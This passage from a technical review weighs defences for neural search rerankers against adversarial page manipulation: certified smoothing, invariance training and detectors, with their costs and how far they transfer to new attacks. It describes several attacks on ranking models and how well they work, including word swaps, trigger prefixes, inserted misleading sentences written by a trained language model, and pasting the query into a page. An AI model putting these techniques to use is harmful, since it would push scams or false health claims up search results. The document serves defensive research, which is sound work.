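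The 30% claim can be checked against the table, which gives Δ for a passage of 58 words, the average length in MS MARCO. With β = 1, Δ is also the gap in average score that a certificate requires, before allowing for sampling error.

| Words changed | 30% masked | 60% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.397 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.788 | 0.284 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.497 |
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.889 |

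An attacker who changes 17 words alters about 30% of the passage and leaves 41 words unchanged. With 30% masking, each copy also shows 41 words, so only one of the 2 × 10¹⁴ possible copies hides all the changes, and Δ is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. No realistic gap between two scores could be that large. At 90% masking, the required gap is still 0.889, so the documents at ranks 10 and 11 would need scores at nearly opposite ends of the scale.

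A certificate for one changed word at 90% masking is more realistic. It requires a gap of 0.103, or about 0.19 with the sampling allowance Wu and colleagues used for 1,000 copies. Some queries probably have a gap that large somewhere in their list, though perhaps not at the rank the search engine wants to protect.

Liu and colleagues also describe a version in which the masked copies vote on which of two documents is more relevant. This could help when the gap between scores is narrow, because a document that scores only slightly higher in nearly every copy still wins nearly all the votes. As with classifiers, the certificate requires the higher-scoring document to win more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, which is possible only if Δ is below 0.5.

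By that test, masking 30% of the 58-word passage can't certify even one changed word. Masking 60% can certify one, and masking 90% can certify at most six. At 90%, the higher document needs 99.7% of the votes for six changed words and about 93% for five, which is close to the number PRADA changes in an average passage. With 17 changed words, Δ is already 0.504 when two words are visible, so the defender would have to show the reranker only one word of each copy, which is too little for any reranker to judge relevance.

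The voting version also requires more tests as the list grows. The document at rank 12 might win more copies against the document at rank 10 than the one at rank 11 does, so a vote between ranks 10 and 11 is not enough to certify the top ten. With 100 candidates, the engine would have to test the tenth document against each of the 90 below it.

The claim about 30% of the content does not hold, but masking can still give a guarantee that covers a few changed words, whatever the attacker replaces them with. A synonym certificate can't give this guarantee. Nobody has yet measured how many queries would pass the corrected test.

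### How RobustMask fared against real attacks

The errors in the proof don't affect the measured attack results, because the averaged ranker can resist attacks even without a valid proof. Liu and colleagues tested it on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 queries with four attacks, each limited to 5% of the text. The attacks were PRADA, the trigger attack PAT, keyword stuffing, and semantic collisions, which are strings unrelated to the query but optimised so that the model scores them as relevant.

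The table gives their results for K = 10. One comparison model had adversarial training on word embeddings, and the other was trained on documents manipulated by PAT.

| Reranker | Keyword stuffing | Semantic collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained on altered embeddings | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Trained on PAT documents | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
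| RobustMask, 30% masked | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

These numbers are attack success rates, so lower is better. *RobustMask* calls them defence success rates in the caption but treats them as attack success rates in the discussion. Only the second reading makes sense, because otherwise undefended BERT would be the best defence against keyword stuffing and PRADA.

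PRADA's success rate falls by about half with 30% masking and by about 70% with 90% masking. The success rates differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, which implies about 42 attacked documents per test, or roughly one for each of the 43 queries with relevance labels. PRADA would then have succeeded in 33 cases against undefended BERT, and in 16, 14 and 10 cases at the three masking rates. The drop from 33 to 16 is too large to be chance, but the drop from 16 to 10 could well be, since the 95% confidence intervals for those two success rates overlap (about 25% to 53% and about 13% to 39%).

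The paper does not define a successful attack in this test. It does remark that PAT is weak at reversing neighbouring positions, which suggests that an attack succeeded if the document just below rank K overtook the one at rank K. That would be much easier than lifting a page from rank 60 into the top ten, so these rates are not comparable with those from the other defences.

Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training defends less well than RobustMask, but their table doesn't support this for PRADA at K = 10. PRADA succeeded in 13 of 42 attacks against the model trained on PAT documents, fewer than against RobustMask at 30% or 60% masking, even though PAT works quite differently from PRADA. The advantage of masking is clearer at K = 20, where PRADA succeeded 85.7% of the time against undefended BERT, 50.0% against the PAT-trained model, and between 21.4% and 28.6% against RobustMask.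 Liu and colleagues claim in the introduction that RobustMask reduces PRADA's success to 16.7%, but that figure appears in neither table.

Masking helped most against keyword stuffing, whose success rate fell from 92.9% to 11.9%. Stuffing depends on a cluster of query words in a small part of the text, and at 90% masking most copies contain few or none of them. Results for PAT were less consistent. At K = 20, its success rate was 24.4% without a defence, 9.8% with 30% masking, 26.8% with 60% and 24.4% with 90%.

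The method also worked on BGE, a retrieval model that converts the query and the document into separate vectors and compares them. PRADA's success rate at K = 10 fell from 35.7% to 21.9%, 2.4% and 0% as masking increased, and with 90% masking all four attacks failed every time. But with only a tenth of each passage left, the attacks might fail because the model's scores no longer depend on the content at all, and Liu and colleagues don't report how well BGE with masking ranks unattacked passages.

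Even a corrected certificate would not cover any of the results for inserted text. To make insertion resemble word replacement, Liu and colleagues put the new text at the start of the document and cut the same amount from the end. This shifts every other word, and because the proof compares documents position by position, almost the whole document counts as changed, far more than 5%. Only PRADA, which replaces words in place, fits the proof's definition of an attack.

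Some of the measured protection may also come from disrupting the attack's search instead of making the ranker less sensitive to changed words. Random masking can make the rankings PRADA uses to choose words unreliable. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect with RanMASK at 90% masking. The TextFooler attack succeeded 52.1% of the time when the defence averaged the classifier's raw outputs and 39.6% when the defence counted votes, which gave the attack less information. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked classifier resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as it averaged over more. It concludes that the apparent robustness comes "largely from attack obfuscation". Liu and colleagues did not report how PRADA's success against RobustMask changed with the number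 of masked copies.

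## What each defence costs when nobody is attacking

Most searches involve no manipulated page, but a defence affects every search. It can worsen the ranking of honest pages and multiply the computation. Researchers disagree about whether worse ranking is avoidable. Proofs show that robustness must reduce accuracy for some kinds of data, but some rerankers have become harder to attack while ranking lists without manipulated pages slightly better than before.

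### Why robustness might have to cost something

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in one simple setting a classifier cannot be robust without losing accuracy on unattacked inputs. Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier uses any pattern that helps, including patterns an attacker can easily change, while a robust one has to do without those.

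The same can happen in ranking. Suppose a reranker has to pick the relevant one of two passages. If it relies on their general meaning, which synonyms don't change, it is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. If it relies on their exact wording, it is right 95% of the time without an attack, because honest authors who answer a question tend to repeat its words. But once an attacker puts the query's verb into the irrelevant passage, a reranker that relies on wording can only guess. The robust reranker is therefore five points less accurate when nobody is attacking, and better training can't close that gap, because the extra accuracy comes from information the attacker controls.

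*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) summarises later proofs of the same kind for linear regression and two-class classification, which hold for any training algorithm and any amount of data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the most robust model at the time had an accuracy of 85% on unaltered images, about ten points below the best non-robust model. But the paper also cites a proof that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict when the classes are separated well enough that no permitted change makes a member of one class look like a member of the other.

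In theory, training a reranker to ignore word substitutions could either help or hurt its ranking when nobody is attacking. No choice of synonyms turns the rice tin advertisement into advice about leftovers, so a reranker that scores it much higher after a substitution is making a mistake, and training away that mistake need not hurt. The training can even help by acting as regularisation, which stops a model from learning accidents of its training data. But when two passages are nearly equal in relevance, their exact wording may be the best evidence for ordering them, and a reranker trained to ignore it may rank them less accurately.

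### What training does to clean lists

Liu and colleagues, who developed perturbation-invariant training, measured MRR@10 on clean lists for three rerankers.

| Defence | ConvKNRM | BERT | PROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2461 | 0.3831 | 0.3902 |
| Random synonyms | 0.2298 | 0.3705 | 0.3783 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.2316 | 0.3743 | 0.3819 |
| Invariance, KL | 0.2498 | 0.3860 | 0.3943 |
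| Invariance, ListNet | 0.2513 | 0.3892 | 0.3971 |
| Invariance, ListMLE | 0.2534 | 0.3910 | 0.3992 |
| CertDR (smoothed) | 0.1816 | 0.3202 | 0.3351 |

Random synonyms lowered BERT's clean effectiveness by 3.3% and plain adversarial training lowered it by 2.3%, as the trade-off argument predicts. All nine results for invariance training are above those for ordinary training, but the gains are small. BERT's largest gain, 0.0079 with ListMLE, is equivalent to moving the relevant passage from second place to first in about 16 of every 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues mark that gain as statistically significant, but not the smaller ones that KL and ListNet gave BERT, and they do not report repeated training runs. It is safer to conclude that invariance training did not reduce clean effectiveness than that it improves ranking.

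A loss on clean lists can still be worth accepting if attacks are common enough. Suppose a share p of queries is attacked as heavily as in the experiment, with nine altered passages in each list. The average MRR@10 is then (1 − p) times the clean value plus p times the value under attack. Plain adversarial training beats ordinary BERT on this average only if p is above 28%, and random synonyms only if p is above 58%. Invariance training is ahead at every p. CertDR never catches up, because its 0.3202 on clean lists is already below the 0.3225 that undefended BERT achieves on attacked ones. (MRR@10 leaves out any harm done by the promoted page itself, which could be a scam.)

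### Invariance or extra training signal

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the unlabelled passages their method can use. If so, more training on more lists might have helped even without any attack. Plain adversarial training also used attacked passages but made clean ranking worse, which suggests that extra text alone is not enough. The comparison is imperfect because plain adversarial training labels every attacked passage irrelevant, sometimes wrongly, while the invariance losses use no labels.

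A better control would keep the same lists and losses but leave the passages unaltered. Liu and colleagues do not report one, but the formulas show that the KL and ListNet terms would then be zero, because the two lists would be identical. Any real gains from those terms therefore come from invariance.

ListMLE's loss, by contrast, was 0.48 in the rice example before any attack, and the reranker can reduce it by widening the gaps between its scores without changing their order. This is a form of self-training, which could change clean ranking even if nobody altered a word. On all three rerankers, ListMLE gave the best clean ranking and ListNet gave the lowest attack success rate. That pattern would make sense if part of ListMLE's clean gain came from self-training.

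Liu and colleagues tried values of the weight λ from 0.2 to 0.8. Clean effectiveness fell near 0.2 and was still rising slightly near 0.8. At λ = 1 the invariance term disappears, leaving ordinary training, which scored 0.3831, less than any of the invariance losses at λ = 0.5. Clean ranking must therefore peak at some λ below 1 and get worse on both sides. This pattern is usual for regularisation, since a little prevents overfitting but too much prevents the model from learning.

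The most recent evidence is from Tamber and colleagues in February 2026. They measured ranking quality without attacks using NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten. The table gives the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, over two years of TREC Deep Learning queries and a set of search tasks from other fields. The last column repeats the average number of gradient-chosen swaps an attacker needed.

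| Training | Clean NDCG@10 | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5 | 62 |
| Paraphrases | 62.3 | 55 |
| Altered embeddings | 62.2 | 76 |
| Penalty on gradient-chosen swaps | 61.5 | 178 |
| Four methods combined | 62.4 | 151 |

Paraphrase training improved clean ranking by 0.8 points but made this attack slightly easier. The penalty on hostile swaps protected best against the attack and did not change clean ranking. Clean gains and robustness were therefore largely separate effects in this experiment, and a reranker's improvement on clean lists is not necessarily due to invariance to word substitutions.

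Tamber and colleagues conclude that effectiveness "does not need to be sacrificed for robustness", but their choice of settings favours that conclusion. They set the main training strength where the loss on clean held-out data was lowest, and they chose the weaker and stronger settings of each method so that this loss stayed below that of ordinary training. When they trained reward models (language models that score a chatbot's answers) with the strong version of the combined method, the clean loss rose above that of ordinary training. Mild robustness training seems not to harm performance on clean data, but stronger training still can.

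Training on altered embeddings gained 0.7 points in the table above, but similar training in *RobustMask* lowered BERT's NDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 queries from 71.0 to 66.8. Differences in strength may also explain this apparent contradiction, although *RobustMask* does not give the size of the alterations. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) used very mild training, with only 7,000 adversarial documents for a first-stage retriever. This reduced the attack's success by a relative 7.9% and raised average NDCG@10 by 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

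### Three measurements of CertDR

Nobody has found that smoothing improves ranking when there is no attack, but estimates of how much it worsens ranking vary widely. Three papers measure the loss in MRR@10: Wu and colleagues' paper introducing CertDR, Liu and colleagues' invariance study, and *RobustMask*.

| Experiment | Collection | Ordinary | CertDR | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification study, 2022 | Documents | 0.4428 | 0.3635 | 17.9% |
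| Invariance study, 2023 | Passages | 0.3831 | 0.3202 | 16.4% |
| Masking study, 2025 | Passages | 0.343 | 0.319 | 7.0% |

The first row has higher values because Wu and colleagues ranked whole web pages, with different queries and candidates. They used only 200 queries, so the true loss could easily differ from their estimate by a few hundredths. The relative losses on documents and passages are nearly the same, so the collection probably isn't the main reason for the spread.

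The base model matters more. On the same passages in the invariance study, CertDR reduced clean effectiveness by 14% for PROP, 16% for BERT and 26% for ConvKNRM. Perhaps models with more pre-training are better at recognising that a replacement word means much the same as the original. ConvKNRM with smoothing scored 0.1816, below BM25's 0.1874, so the ranking would have been better without the neural reranker.

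The masking study used PairLM, a version of BERT trained to compare two passages. Its ordinary score of 34.3 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was already below the 35.2 of the standard BERT reranker in the same table. The different base model or CertDR's settings could explain some of the smaller loss. None of the three papers gives the size of the replacement sets. Very large sets lowered the ordinary accuracy of Ye and colleagues' film-review classifier by about 20 points, so this setting alone could account for the whole difference.

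Smoothing lowers ranking quality far more without noisy training, in which the reranker learns from randomly altered documents. Wu and colleagues found that without it, MRR@10 fell to 0.2259, about half the original value. CertDR redraws every word in each copy of a document, so if each word has ten possible replacements, including itself, a copy keeps on average one word in ten. The query stays the same, so many exact matches between query and document disappear. This makes the scores less accurate, and averaging 1,000 of them doesn't correct an error they share.

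Noisy training recovered 63% of the loss in the certification study and 84% in the masking study, where the score without noisy training was 19.5. Training can't recover the rest of the loss if smoothing caused it by discarding information about wording.

### Did RobustMask measure its own cost?

*RobustMask* reports a much smaller loss for masking. PairLM's MRR@10 on the MS MARCO development queries fell from 34.3 to 34.0 after training with 30% of the words masked, and to 34.1 with 60%. *RobustMask* presents this as a clear advantage over CertDR, which scored 31.9.

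According to the paper's discussion, these scores come from clean text without mask tokens. The reranker was trained on masked passages but tested on whole ones, with one pass each and no averaging. The scores therefore show that training on masked text does little harm, but they don't measure the effect of ranking by masked copies, as the smoothed ranker does.

The CertDR figures in the same table must come from altered text. Without noisy training, CertDR's underlying reranker is PairLM, which would score 34.3 on unaltered passages, not 19.5. The table therefore compares CertDR's scores with random replacements applied to RobustMask's scores without random masking.

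The paper tests the smoothed ranker on the TREC 2019 queries, with 50, 100 and 200 masked copies per passage. It presents the results only as a chart and describes them as a minor decline in most cases, with MRR@10 falling less at 20% masking. The number of copies made little difference. The test can rule out a collapse in ranking quality, but it can't distinguish a loss of 1% from one of 4%. It has only 43 labelled queries, so MRR@10 drops by 1.2 points if the first relevant passage moves from first place to second on a single query.

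The scores on the MS MARCO queries stop at 60% masking, but the defence protected best against real attacks at 90%. Any corrected certificate for more than one changed word in an average passage would also come at 90%. How much ranking quality the defence loses on a large set of queries when nobody is attacking is therefore unknown at the masking rate where it is most useful.

### Computation for each query

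The table shows how many passes through the network each defence needs to rank 100 candidates.

| Defence | Passes per query |
|---|---|
| None, or any of the training methods | 100 |
| Detector that runs when the page is indexed | 100 |
| Detector that runs for each query | 200 |
| Smoothing with 50 copies | 5,000 |
| Smoothing with 200 copies | 20,000 |
| Smoothing with 1,000 copies | 100,000 |

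If the hardware can score 1,000 passages a second, ordinary reranking takes a tenth of a second, while smoothing takes 5 seconds with 50 copies of each candidate and 20 seconds with 200. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. The last row shows what it would take to use 1,000 copies of every candidate, the number Wu and colleagues used for their certificates.

A document-only detector can run at indexing. Its main harm to clean ranking is that it removes a few relevant documents. Smoothing a cross-encoder requires work at query time, because the engine could prepare the random copies in advance but can't score them until it knows the query.

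Retrievers such as BGE could use smoothing without adding computation to each search. If the score is the dot product of a query vector and a passage vector, the average score over many copies of a passage equals the dot product of the query vector and the average of the copies' vectors. The engine could compute that average once, when it indexes the passage. *RobustMask* tests BGE but does not mention this possibility.

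The paper says that RobustMask has "low overhead with short runtime" because BERT is a small model, but it gives no timings. It tests the smoothed ranker only on the TREC queries, explaining that the MS MARCO development set would have taken too long. That set has 6,980 queries with 1,000 candidates each, so even 50 copies of each candidate would require 349 million passes.

### The one-time cost of training

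Invariance training does its extra computation before the engine goes into service. Wu and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because running an attack at every training step would be "prohibitively slow". Liu and colleagues list the time needed to attack their million or so training passages as a limitation of their method but do not say how long it took.

Generating a million attacked passages for training would take roughly 20 million passes, assuming 20 trial scores per passage, one for each word PRADA may change. Smoothing with 50 copies adds 4,900 passes to every query, so it would match that total after about 4,100 queries. Even if the attack needed 1,000 trials per passage, smoothing would need more passes than training after about 200,000 queries, which a large search engine receives in minutes. The engine would have to repeat the training whenever it replaced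 its reranker, but that hardly changes the comparison.

Training can take even less compute. Tamber and colleagues use single edits that need no full search, and their combined method picks one kind of edit at random for each passage, so the reranker doesn't have to process every kind.

### Cheaper smoothing

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the computation that smoothing requires, mostly for image classifiers. *RRISE* (2026) reviews earlier attempts, such as using fewer samples for easy inputs or reusing results from related models. It notes that these methods still run the model on noisy copies of every new input, and describes them as hard to deploy where response time matters.

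*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise would spread through the network, which it treats as approximately linear around the input. On two image collections, this made certification nearly ten times faster and raised certified accuracy. The method may not carry over to masking, because the approximation suits small changes to pixels and hiding a word is a large, abrupt change. Even with a tenfold reduction, 100 candidates at 50 copies each would still need 500 passes.

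*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* achieves the largest reduction, from 2,000 passes per image to 51. The certificate takes only one of those passes, but the smoothed classifier still needs the other 50 to produce its answer. The faster method also misses some inputs that the full one would certify. Running the full method on those inputs recovers them but reduces the overall speed-up to about 2.4 times. For a reranker, 50 passes per candidate already add up to the 5,000 passes that make a smoothed search slow, so this approach would speed up certification without making the ranking itself much faster.

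In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) train text models so that their output can't change sharply when a word is substituted, and they calculate a limit on that change from the model's first and second derivatives. This raised certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods, and they describe accuracy on unattacked text as competitive. A reranker trained this way might not need random copies, but nobody seems to have tried it.

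An engine could also smooth only the top of the list. It would rank all 100 candidates normally and then average the scores of 50 copies of each of the first 20, which takes 1,100 passes instead of 5,000. A page that had reached the top 20 through substitutions might then drop, but an unaltered page it had pushed out of the top 20 would not return, and the certificate would no longer cover the whole list. No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement or timed any smoothed reranker in a working search engine.

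## Attacks the defence was not built for

A defence that stops PRADA without hurting ordinary ranking may still fail against a different attack, even when the attacker knows nothing about the defence. Researchers' second disagreement is about whether protection carries over to other attacks. Supporters of certification see it as a way to end the contest between attackers and defenders, because a proof covers methods that nobody has invented yet. In their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu et al. (2024) still count unseen attacks among the open problems, because defences often work well when their designers know the attack, but real search engines face many methods, some of them unknown.

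Both views can be right, because an attack can be new in two ways. It may search differently for a familiar kind of change, for example by choosing synonyms better, or it may make a different kind of change, such as adding a sentence. A synonym certificate holds however the attacker searches for synonyms, but it gives no protection against an added sentence. Trained rerankers and detectors have no guarantee in either case, so only tests can show how far their protection extends.

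### Why detectors fail on other attacks

Chen and colleagues trained detectors on examples of one attack and tested them on the others. PRADA replaces words, PAT puts trigger words at the start of a passage, and IDEM inserts a fluent sentence. The table gives the accuracy of detectors that receive only the document, and chance accuracy is again 50%.

| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
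| RoBERTa trained on PRADA | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on PAT | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% | 68.4% |
| RoBERTa trained on IDEM | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% | 67.6% |
| Acceptability, threshold set on PRADA | 81.1% | 80.5% | 58.1% | 73.0% |

Each RoBERTa detector is nearly perfect on the attack it was trained on and close to useless on the other two. The detector trained on PRADA flagged none of the 3,472 IDEM passages and only 0.4% of the PAT passages, so the 50% scores come from letting almost everything through rather than from random guessing.

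The training data is the likely reason. Each manipulated passage is paired with its original, which has the same topic and mostly the same words, so the only reliable difference between the two is what the attack tool did. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh et al., 2024) shows what three of these tools did to one passage about prenatal vitamins. PRADA changed "minerals" to "metallurgical" and "you are taking" to "you are took". PAT put "no, if anyone could even take preca" at the front. IDEM added the sentence "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." A classifier can detect PRADA from misfit words like "took", but IDEM's sentence contains none.

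The classifier then stops learning before it picks up anything more general. Each training example changes the classifier's weights in proportion to p − y, where p is its predicted probability of "manipulated", and y is 1 for a manipulated passage and 0 for an original. Once misfit words alone bring p close to y on almost every example, these changes shrink towards zero. Chen and colleagues did not examine which features their classifiers used, so this explanation is an inference from the results.

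A detector trained on one attack may partly carry over to another that changes passages in a similar way. IDEM and PAT both add text that echoes the query, and a BERT detector trained on IDEM flagged 27% of PAT passages, or 46% when it also received the query. With the query, it flagged only 1.2% of passages from PRADA, which adds no text.

The acceptability test has the best overall accuracy in the table, at 73.0%, because it looks for bad grammar in general. However, Chen and colleagues used attack examples to set its threshold, and it does little better than chance on IDEM. The accuracy figure also overstates how useful the test would be in practice, because the evaluation data has equal numbers of honest and manipulated documents. If 1,000 candidates included one document manipulated by each of the three attacks, the test would catch about two of the three and remove about 215 honest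 documents. RoBERTa trained only on PRADA would catch one and remove about one honest document, so it would be the better choice for a search engine.

Adding more attacks to the training data lowers accuracy only slightly. RoBERTa trained on all three attacks was 99.0% accurate on PRADA, 99.2% on PAT and 96.1% on IDEM, each less than one point below the specialised detector. The benchmark results don't include a detector trained on two attacks and tested on the third. That test would be closer to what a search engine faces, since it can train on every published attack but must also detect new ones.

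### Does training carry over better?

Liu and colleagues tested perturbation-invariant training only against word substitution. They list this as a limitation and leave other attacks, including unseen ones, to future work. The 2024 survey repeats their results without testing the method on another attack. Its benchmark, BestIR, collects datasets for such tests, including Chen and colleagues' dataset, but includes no scores for defences.

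Experiments with other training methods suggest that protection carries over to new attacks better in rerankers than in detectors, though unevenly. In the *RobustMask* tests, training on PAT documents also protected against PRADA, but training on altered embeddings made semantic collisions more successful. Tamber and colleagues trained on gradient-chosen swaps, which gave much less protection against swaps suggested by a language model.

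Added sentences are harder for invariance training to handle because the right ranking is no longer clear. When an attacker replaces words with true synonyms, the page keeps its meaning and should keep its rank, but an added sentence changes the information on the page. The passage about prenatal vitamins originally ranked 91st for the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?" and didn't answer it. EMPRA added a sentence claiming that anyone can take them during pregnancy, and the passage rose to first place. With IDEM's sentence about children instead, it rose to second.

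A reranker that promotes these pages isn't clearly wrong about relevance, since each now contains an answer to the query. But nobody has checked whether the answers are true, and a reranker that only compares a query with a passage can't. If engineers trained it to ignore every added sentence, it would also ignore honest authors' improvements to their pages. To extend invariance training to added text, they would first have to decide which additions should affect a page's score.

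### Changes outside a certificate

The synonym certificate covers only documents made by replacing words with listed synonyms. Adding any word puts a document outside this set. Rewriting a sentence usually does too, because it changes the number or order of the words. Even swapping two neighbouring words does, because it leaves two positions holding a word that is not a synonym of the original.

A synonym certificate also doesn't cover an attack if even one replacement is missing from the defender's list. It would cover PRADA's version of the vitamin passage only if the list included "metallurgical" for "minerals" and "took" for "taking". A defender could add more synonyms, but each one can lower a word's smallest overlap and so raise the limit o_d on what an attack can gain. Fewer queries would then pass.

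The certificate holds against unseen attack methods that use only listed synonyms. Liu et al., for example, describe attacks designed to promote one page for a whole group of queries on the same topic, which PRADA was not designed to do. If such an attack kept to the listed synonyms, every certificate already issued for those queries would remain valid.

A corrected masking certificate would cover words outside the list, but only a few of them, and an insertion near the start of a page would still count as changing nearly every word after it. An attacker could avoid shifting the text by replacing 12 words of a 58-word passage with a 12-word sentence, the longest that IDEM uses. Even with 90% of the words masked, this could raise the average score by up to 0.77, compared with 0.10 for one changed word. A certificate would need a gap between scores larger than 0.77.

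The table shows which changes each defence covers. For the certificates, "covered" means that a proof is possible if the gap between scores is large enough. For the other two defences, the entries describe the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

| Change to the page | Synonym certificate | Corrected masking certificate | Invariance training | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
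| Many listed synonyms | Covered | Not covered | Tested with PRADA | Tested with PRADA |
| One word from outside the list | Not covered | Covered | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| An added sentence | Not covered | Not covered | Not tested | Tested with IDEM |
| A fully rewritten page | Not covered | Not covered | Not tested | Not tested |

### One added word

In January 2026, Karmakar and colleagues showed that an attack outside the synonym set can work with a single word. Besides replacing a word, they tried adding the one that best represents the query. Placing it at the start of the passage raised the rank of 44% to 57% of passages on BERT and 50% to 57% on monoT5. Using the reranker's internals to choose the position increased these rates to 87% to 91% on BERT and 59% to 65% on monoT5, with average rises of about 8 to 13 places. On monoT5, this nearly matched PRADA's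 success rate with far fewer changes.

Passages between about rank 40 and rank 80 were the most vulnerable. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that passages near the top already have scores close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too far from the query for one word to help. A typical rise from those middle ranks would leave the passage outside the top ten. The strongest version of the attack also requires access to the model, which an outside attacker rarely has.

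The study did not test any defence or detector. A perplexity filter would probably miss the change. In a 58-word passage, a word that makes the text 1,000 times less probable raises perplexity by only about 13%, much less than perplexity ordinarily varies between web pages.

The added word does not have to relate to the query. The survey by Liu et al. describes work in which adding prompts such as "true" to documents promoted them in monoT5 and similar rerankers. MonoT5 outputs "true" for a relevant passage, so this attack exploits a feature of the model unrelated to synonyms.

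### Added sentences: EMPRA and CRAFT

EMPRA converts sentences from the target page into vectors, moves these towards the query and the current top result, and converts them back into text. It then adds one of the resulting passages to the page. Bigdeli and colleagues tested it on the MiniLM cross-encoder from the detection benchmark, using MS MARCO queries. The table shows the share of attacked passages that reached the top ten. Unlike the trained surrogate, the generic model was not trained on the target's rankings.

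| Attack | From ranks 51–100, trained surrogate | From ranks 51–100, generic model | From ranks 996–1,000, trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 74.3% | 64.9% |

EMPRA could lift almost any document in the top 100 to the first page of results, and it still worked without a surrogate model of the target. Liu et al. and Wu et al. tested their defences only against PRADA, which is a weaker attack.

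An attacker hardly needs a sophisticated method. Pasting the query at the start of a passage brought 86.9% of passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten, about as many as IDEM. A filter could look for exact copies of the query, but the other attacks avoid including them.

The EMPRA study included an acceptability classifier, which flagged 28% of EMPRA's documents and 22% of untouched ones. If EMPRA has manipulated 3 in 1,000 pages, a flag raises the chance that a page is manipulated from 0.30% to only 0.38%. Two human annotators did no better, judging 59% of EMPRA's documents normal but only 50% of the originals. Bigdeli and colleagues did not test EMPRA against a hardened reranker, a detector trained on attacks, or a certified ranker.

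In *Led to Mislead*, published in May 2026, Bigdeli and colleagues present CRAFT, a large language model trained to write the added sentence. They trained it first on insertions that had worked against MiniLM, then to prefer the more successful ones. CRAFT adds about 20 tokens to a page and, once trained, needs neither a surrogate nor repeated trials against the target.

On the TREC 2019 queries, CRAFT moved 79.5% of passages from ranks 51 to 100 into MiniLM's top ten, and 56.9% of passages from the very bottom of the list. EMPRA moved 78.7% and 44.2% in the same test, so CRAFT's advantage is mainly on passages that start at the bottom.

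On MS MARCO queries, CRAFT's success rate from ranks 51 to 100 was only 44.5%, and EMPRA's was 43.5%, less than half of EMPRA's best rate in 2024. The choice of queries probably explains much of the difference. Bigdeli and colleagues began with 1,000 queries and found strong insertions for 875 of them. They used 800 of those for training and tested on the remaining 200 queries, including the 125 without a strong insertion. These attack-resistant queries made up 12.5% of the original sample but 62.5% of the test, so the lower rates are a poor guide to how often the attacks would work on ordinary queries.

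Simple detectors can barely distinguish CRAFT's passages from the originals. CRAFT's passages had an average perplexity of 42.5, compared with 45.1 for the originals, and both sets had an average acceptability score of 0.8. A keyword spam filter flagged about as many CRAFT passages as originals, but it flagged more EMPRA passages.

The study didn't test a classifier trained on CRAFT's output. Such a classifier might do much better, as RoBERTa did on IDEM. Bigdeli and colleagues have released CRAFT's models, so defenders can generate the training examples. The 2023 transfer results give little reason to expect a detector trained only on older attacks to recognise CRAFT's output.

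### Rerankers built from large language models

*Led to Mislead* also tests the attacks on two newer kinds of ranker, neither with any added defence. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B compares separate vectors for the query and the passage. RankZephyr, a reranker built on the language model Mistral-7B, reads 20 passages at a time and ranks them. The table gives the share of passages from ranks 51 to 100 in MiniLM's ranking that reached the top ten on the TREC 2019 queries.

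| Attack | MiniLM | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| IDEM | 63.9% | 31.9% | 23.2% |
| EMPRA | 78.7% | 49.9% | 32.1% |
| CRAFT | 79.5% | 53.7% | 41.1% |

RankZephyr was the hardest model to attack, but CRAFT still got two in five passages into its top ten. PRADA's synonyms raised only 23.9% of passages on RankZephyr, compared with 73.1% on MiniLM, and on average the altered passages fell by 1.7 places. This does not prove that RankZephyr is robust to synonyms, because the attacks were prepared against other models. An attacker who chose the words using RankZephyr's own rankings might do better.

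It is still unknown whether the three defences would help such a reranker. The main studies of all three used BERT and other small models. The closest evidence comes from Tamber and colleagues, who trained a reranker built from Qwen3-0.6B, and from Yu and colleagues, whose detector protects rankings by language models. Neither team tested synonym substitution.

A document-only detector would be the easiest to reuse, since it does not use the reranker. Invariance training would need more work, because its losses compare scores and RankZephyr outputs a ranking, not scores.

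The certificates fit worst because their proofs assume that each document has its own score between 0 and 1, which no other document can affect. When a model reads 20 passages together, changing one of them can also change the order of the other 19, so the gap test no longer proves anything. Smoothing would also take far more computation, because the defender would have to run the model on many altered copies of the list, and RankZephyr has about seven billion parameters, roughly 60 times as many as the standard BERT. Liu et al. expect defences in general to need more computation as language models grow.

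## Attackers who know the defence

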